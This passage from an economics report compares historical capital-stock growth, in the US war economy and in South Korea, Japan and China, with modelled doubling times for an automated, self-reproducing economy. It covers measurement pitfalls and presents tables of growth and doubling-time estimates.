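**Both growth rates should be for stocks.** If a country has 100 machines and builds 2 in one year, 4 in the next and 8 in the year after, its yearly production of machines doubles each year. But its stock grows only from 100 to 114, and at that rate would take about 16 years to double. The two rates agree only when growth has been steady for a long time. For example, Denain and Rivière estimate that the yearly output of humanoid robots doubles every six months, while Forethought reports that the last doubling in the number of robots in the world took six years. The gap is partly because the second figure covers older types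 of robot, which sell more slowly.

**The boundary around inputs must be the same in each case.** Leaving out suppliers usually makes growth look too fast, as it did for Ukraine's drone workshops. A boundary can also leave out new capital. Braun and McGrattan (1993), in *The Macroeconomics of War and Peace*, show that the American manufacturing capital stock shrank during the war if government-owned plant is ignored. They cite an estimate by Robert Gordon that includes this plant, in which the stock grew by 30 per cent between 1940 and 1945. Ignoring the plant also inflates productivity growth, because the output of the missing factories looks like greater efficiency. Total factor productivity appears to grow by 4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944 without the government plant, compared with 2.5 per cent when it is included.

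**The comparison should start from full utilisation.** Braun and McGrattan's figure for productivity growth falls again, to 1.8 per cent, when they allow for machines running longer hours. Field finds, from more than a century of American data, that falling unemployment also raises productivity growth, with each percentage-point fall adding roughly one percentage point on top of the trend. Unemployment fell by 13.4 points between 1940 and 1944, which by this rule would raise productivity by about 13 per cent without any new machines. Running hours should match too, so a war economy on double shifts should be compared with Binder's results for emergency running rather than those for present hours.

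**Growth should be counted net of wear and withdrawals.** A stock that adds 12 per cent a year would double in under six years without wear, but takes 23 years if it loses 9 per cent a year to wear. Mistakes about wear matter most when growth is slow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that machines wear out with age, and calculates that if they wore out in proportion to use, growth in emergency running would be about 2.5 percentage points lower. That hardly affects an economy growing at 85 per cent a year. But American business capital grew at only 3.7 per cent a year during the war, and taking off 2.5 points would lengthen its doubling time from 19 years to 58. Withdrawals from storage should be subtracted too, since Russia's refurbished tanks, for example, came from a stock it already had.

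Wear rates might also change. In Moorhouse's interview, Binder argues that a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. If the economy doubles every year, it is a thousand times larger after ten years, so a building that lasts fifty years is worth little more than one that lasts ten.

**A like-for-like comparison has to treat labour the same way on both sides.** War plants took workers from other jobs or from unemployment, whereas a self-reproducing economy has to build its workers. Leaving out the cost of building them barely changes Binder's growth rate at his central estimates, but nearly doubles it if robots and computing cost ten times as much. The opposite error is to treat past growth of capital, which a limited workforce held back, as a ceiling for an economy that can add workers as fast as it adds machines.

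A like-for-like comparison has to cover enough time for new capital to build further capital. If a factory takes a year to build and then three years to produce its own value in capital goods, it needs four years to reproduce itself. Most American war plants had less time than that before the war ended. One test is whether yearly additions keep pace with the stock. Additions to government-owned war plant fell behind, from 256 per cent of the existing stock in 1942 to 12 per cent in 1945.

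**A like-for-like comparison requires physical quantities where prices shift.** If robot output rises tenfold while the price falls by 70 per cent, the number of robots has doubled 3.3 times but spending on them only 1.6 times. A whole capital stock has no single physical unit, so it has to be measured in money, and the choice of valuation can matter a great deal. After the war the government sold many of its plants to the firms that ran them, at an average of 27 per cent of the original cost, according to Braun and McGrattan. At 27 per cent of its listed value, the government plant of 1945 would be worth less than $14 billion instead of $50 billion, and the total stock of business capital would have grown by barely 1 per cent in five years.

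The resale value understates what the plants could do in wartime, since few buyers in 1946 needed a bomber factory. But self-reproducing capital has to be able to make other capital, and the resale value may be the better guide to that ability.

### Scoring the candidates

The table gives scores for five measures that a forecaster might take from history. The scores are judgements, and some depend on how carefully the statisticians collected the data.

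| Condition | Munitions output | One plant's output | Machine-tool stock | Electricity capacity | Total capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a stock | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Includes suppliers | No | No | No | No | Yes, except imports |
| Unaffected by longer hours | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Net of wear and withdrawals | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Labour can grow with capital | No | No | No | No | No |
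| Long enough for reinvestment | No | No | Partly | Over decades | Over decades |
| Uses physical units | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Munitions output and the output of a single plant are the least suitable measures for a like-for-like comparison. A single plant's output can at least be counted in tanks or aircraft, but even those counts can mislead. Field describes how thousands of new aircraft flew straight from the production line to modification centres, where workers removed newly installed equipment and replaced it.

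Machine tools and power stations are easy to count, but a worn-out lathe counts the same as a new one until its owner scraps it. Electricity capacity is a useful measure because every industry needs power. Utilities also have little room for a one-off gain from longer hours, since American utilities already run for about 140 hours a week, compared with 40 in construction. However, a country that imports its turbines may increase its electricity capacity much faster than its ability to build power stations.

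The total capital stock is the best single measure. Its main weakness is its reliance on prices and depreciation formulas, so counts of machines and kilowatts are a useful check. No measure meets the condition on labour, because no past economy could manufacture workers.

### Arms output and the transition phase

Wartime arms output can fairly be compared with the machinery output of an automated economy during its transition phase, since both grow mainly because capacity moves from other uses.

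Machinery needs about four doublings to reach its share in Binder's fastest-growing mix. By the War Production Board's figures, munitions output doubled 4.3 times between 1940 and 1943, or about once every eight months. At that pace, machinery would reach its new share in a little under three years. This is roughly consistent with Binder's model, in which electricity output, the slowest to grow, takes between 2.4 and four years to double for the first time in emergency running.

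Construction would need only two doublings. According to Braun and McGrattan, federal purchases of structures rose twelvefold between 1938 and 1942, or 3.6 doublings in four years. Much of this increase was redirected civilian building, but the transition phase would also begin by redirecting civilian building.

Binder's planner has to keep consumption at its present level, and the American war economy matches that condition better than the British one. According to Braun and McGrattan, real consumption in the United States fell between 1941 and 1942 and then rose for the rest of the war, although households could not buy new cars. British households cut their spending on durable goods by 74 per cent and on food by 13 per cent between 1939 and 1944.

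The two cases still differ in two ways. The United States could draw on idle workers in 1940, whereas an automated economy would first have to build many of its robots. Arms makers needed machinery only until their plants were complete, but machinery makers in the transition phase would be supplying one another as well as everyone else, so a shortage of one type of machine could delay them more. The wartime pace is therefore good evidence that an economy can change what it makes within about three years, though this particular change would probably take somewhat longer.

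### Capital stocks and the von Neumann growth rate

The von Neumann growth rate describes a whole capital stock, so it should be compared with the growth of national capital stocks. The fastest sustained growth of this kind occurred in peacetime East Asia.

*Economic Growth in East Asia* reproduces estimates by the economists Kim and Lau of how much capital contributed to growth in several countries. In South Korea, output grew by 8.6 per cent a year from 1960 to 1990, and capital accounted for 67 per cent of that, or 5.8 percentage points. In Japan, output grew by 6.7 per cent a year from 1957 to 1990, and capital accounted for 49 per cent, or 3.3 points. Dividing these contributions by the weight of capital in production gives the growth rate of the capital stock.

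A weight between 0.3 and 0.5 implies that Japan's capital grew by 7 to 11 per cent a year and South Korea's by 12 to 19 per cent. The lower end is more likely for South Korea, because other estimates suggest that its ratio of capital to output roughly tripled between 1960 and 1995, which also implies capital growth of about 12 per cent a year.

Herd (2020), in *Estimating Capital Formation and Capital Stock by Economic Sector in China*, finds that China's ratio of business capital to output rose only slightly over 40 years. Business capital must therefore have grown a little faster than output, which grew by about 9 per cent a year according to official figures. In the last of those four decades, housing and infrastructure surged, so China's total capital stock grew faster than its business capital.

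| Capital stock | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US nonfarm business, 1940–45 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| US manufacturing, 1940–45 | 5.2% | 13 years |
| Japan, 1957–90 | 7–11% | 6–11 years |
| Chinese business, about 1980–2020 | 9–10% | 7–8 years |
| South Korea, 1960–90 | about 12% | 6 years |
| Automated economy, some output consumed | 23–57% | 1.2–3 years |
| Automated economy, everything reinvested | 45–95% | 9–18 months |

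The last two rows are Binder's results with construction lags. South Korea's capital grew in peacetime about three times as fast as American business capital did during the war. If people consumed part of the automated economy's output, it would double two to five times as fast as South Korea's.

Saving and labour both limited growth in East Asia. Young notes in *The Tyranny of Numbers* that the investment share doubled, tripled or quadrupled in the fast-growing East Asian economies, and finds that their productivity growth was not exceptional. K-Developedia, an online archive on Korean development, puts South Korea's investment rate at 30 to 40 per cent from the mid-1970s, peaking at 40 per cent in 1991.

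Kim and Lau's figures imply that labour input grew more slowly than capital, by only 2 or 3 per cent a year in South Korea and less than 1 per cent in Japan. If South Korea's capital grew by 12 per cent a year and its output by 8.6 per cent, the capital needed for each unit of output (v in the growth formula) rose 2.8-fold in thirty years. To keep capital growing at 12 per cent, the share of output invested had to rise almost as much. It could not rise that much again, because tripling a 40 per cent share would take more than all of output. South Korea's capital growth therefore depended partly on a rising share of output, as American arms production did.

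A rough calculation shows how much labour mattered. South Korea's capital grew by 12 per cent a year after losing 6 per cent to wear, so the country added 18 per cent a year before wear. If v had not risen, the higher investment share at the end of the period would have raised that to about 50 per cent, and capital would have doubled in under two years, which is within Binder's range. This is only an illustration, because South Korea's low starting ratio partly reflected an economy of small farms with few machines.

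Trade also helped. Young calls the growth of East Asian manufacturing exports virtually unprecedented, and a country that exports on that scale can buy machinery abroad before it can make its own. The world as a whole cannot import machinery, so six years may be too short a benchmark for a closed economy that depends on human workers.

### If the war effort had gone into capital goods

None of the war economies tried to grow its capital as fast as it could. Braun and McGrattan put British government investment in fixed capital at just over 3 per cent of national output in 1940 and 1941, falling to about 1 per cent after the United States entered the war. The following is this report's own calculation of how fast American capital could have grown if the whole war effort had gone into factories, machines and infrastructure.

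With 40 per cent of output reinvested, a capital-output ratio of 2 and wear of 5 per cent a year, growth is 0.40/2 − 0.05 = 0.15, and capital doubles in 4.6 years. The 40 per cent share is realistic, since Braun and McGrattan put American military spending at its peak at about 40 per cent of gross national product. The other two values need adjusting. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a ratio of about 1.5 for the United States today, and yearly wear of 10 to 20 per cent for equipment and 2 to 4 per cent for structures. If each makes up half of the stock, total wear is between 6 and 12 per cent. With a ratio of 1.5 and wear at the midpoint of 9 per cent, capital doubles in 3.9 years.

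| Share reinvested | Capital-output ratio | Wear per year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0 | 5% | 15% | 4.6 years |
| 40% | 1.5 | 9% | 18% | 3.9 years |
| 40% | 1.5 | 6% | 21% | 3.4 years |
| 40% | 1.5 | 12% | 15% | 4.7 years |
| 40% | 2.0 | 9% | 11% | 6.3 years |
| 30% | 1.5 | 9% | 11% | 6.3 years |
| 50% | 1.5 | 9% | 24% | 2.8 years |
| 40% | 1.0 | 9% | 31% | 2.2 years |

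The last row assumes that the whole economy runs its capital for 50 per cent more hours. Aircraft plants nearly managed this, but power stations could not have.

Counting only industrial plant would give a much shorter doubling time. At the Defense Plant Corporation's costs, the country's industrial capacity would have cost $54 billion to $70 billion to build, about as much as the munitions the country made in 1944. If factories had been as easy to produce as munitions, the country could have duplicated its industrial capacity in about a year. But the second set of factories would have had no power stations, mines, railways or workers of its own.

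Even 3.9 years is optimistic, mainly because the workforce would grow far less than the stock of machines. By Braun and McGrattan's figures, the number of people in private work or the armed forces rose by 24 per cent, from 49 million in 1941 to 61 million in 1944. Suppose all of them had worked in the civilian economy from the first day, and labour has a weight of 0.7 in production, as in Field's calculations. The first doubling of capital would then take 4.7 years, and the second would take about 13 because there would be no more workers to add.

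Construction lags would also lengthen the first doubling. If new capital started work an average of one year after the economy produced it, the basic estimate would rise from 3.9 years to 4.9. That lag corresponds to projects that take about two years to build, which is long for a wartime factory but short for a large dam or power station.

The capital-goods industries were also too small in 1941 to use 40 per cent of national output. Toolmakers, builders and steelmakers would have had to expand first, as arms makers did. If their share of output had risen along the same path as the military share, and investment had always been enough to replace worn-out capital, the first doubling would have taken about five years from the start of 1941. Even that pace might have been too fast for toolmakers, who would have needed more than two and a half years at their peak wartime rate to double the number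 of machines in metalworking.

With all three limits applied and the workforce growing as it did during the war, capital would have doubled in about seven years. That is nearly three times as fast as it actually grew, but slightly slower than in South Korea.
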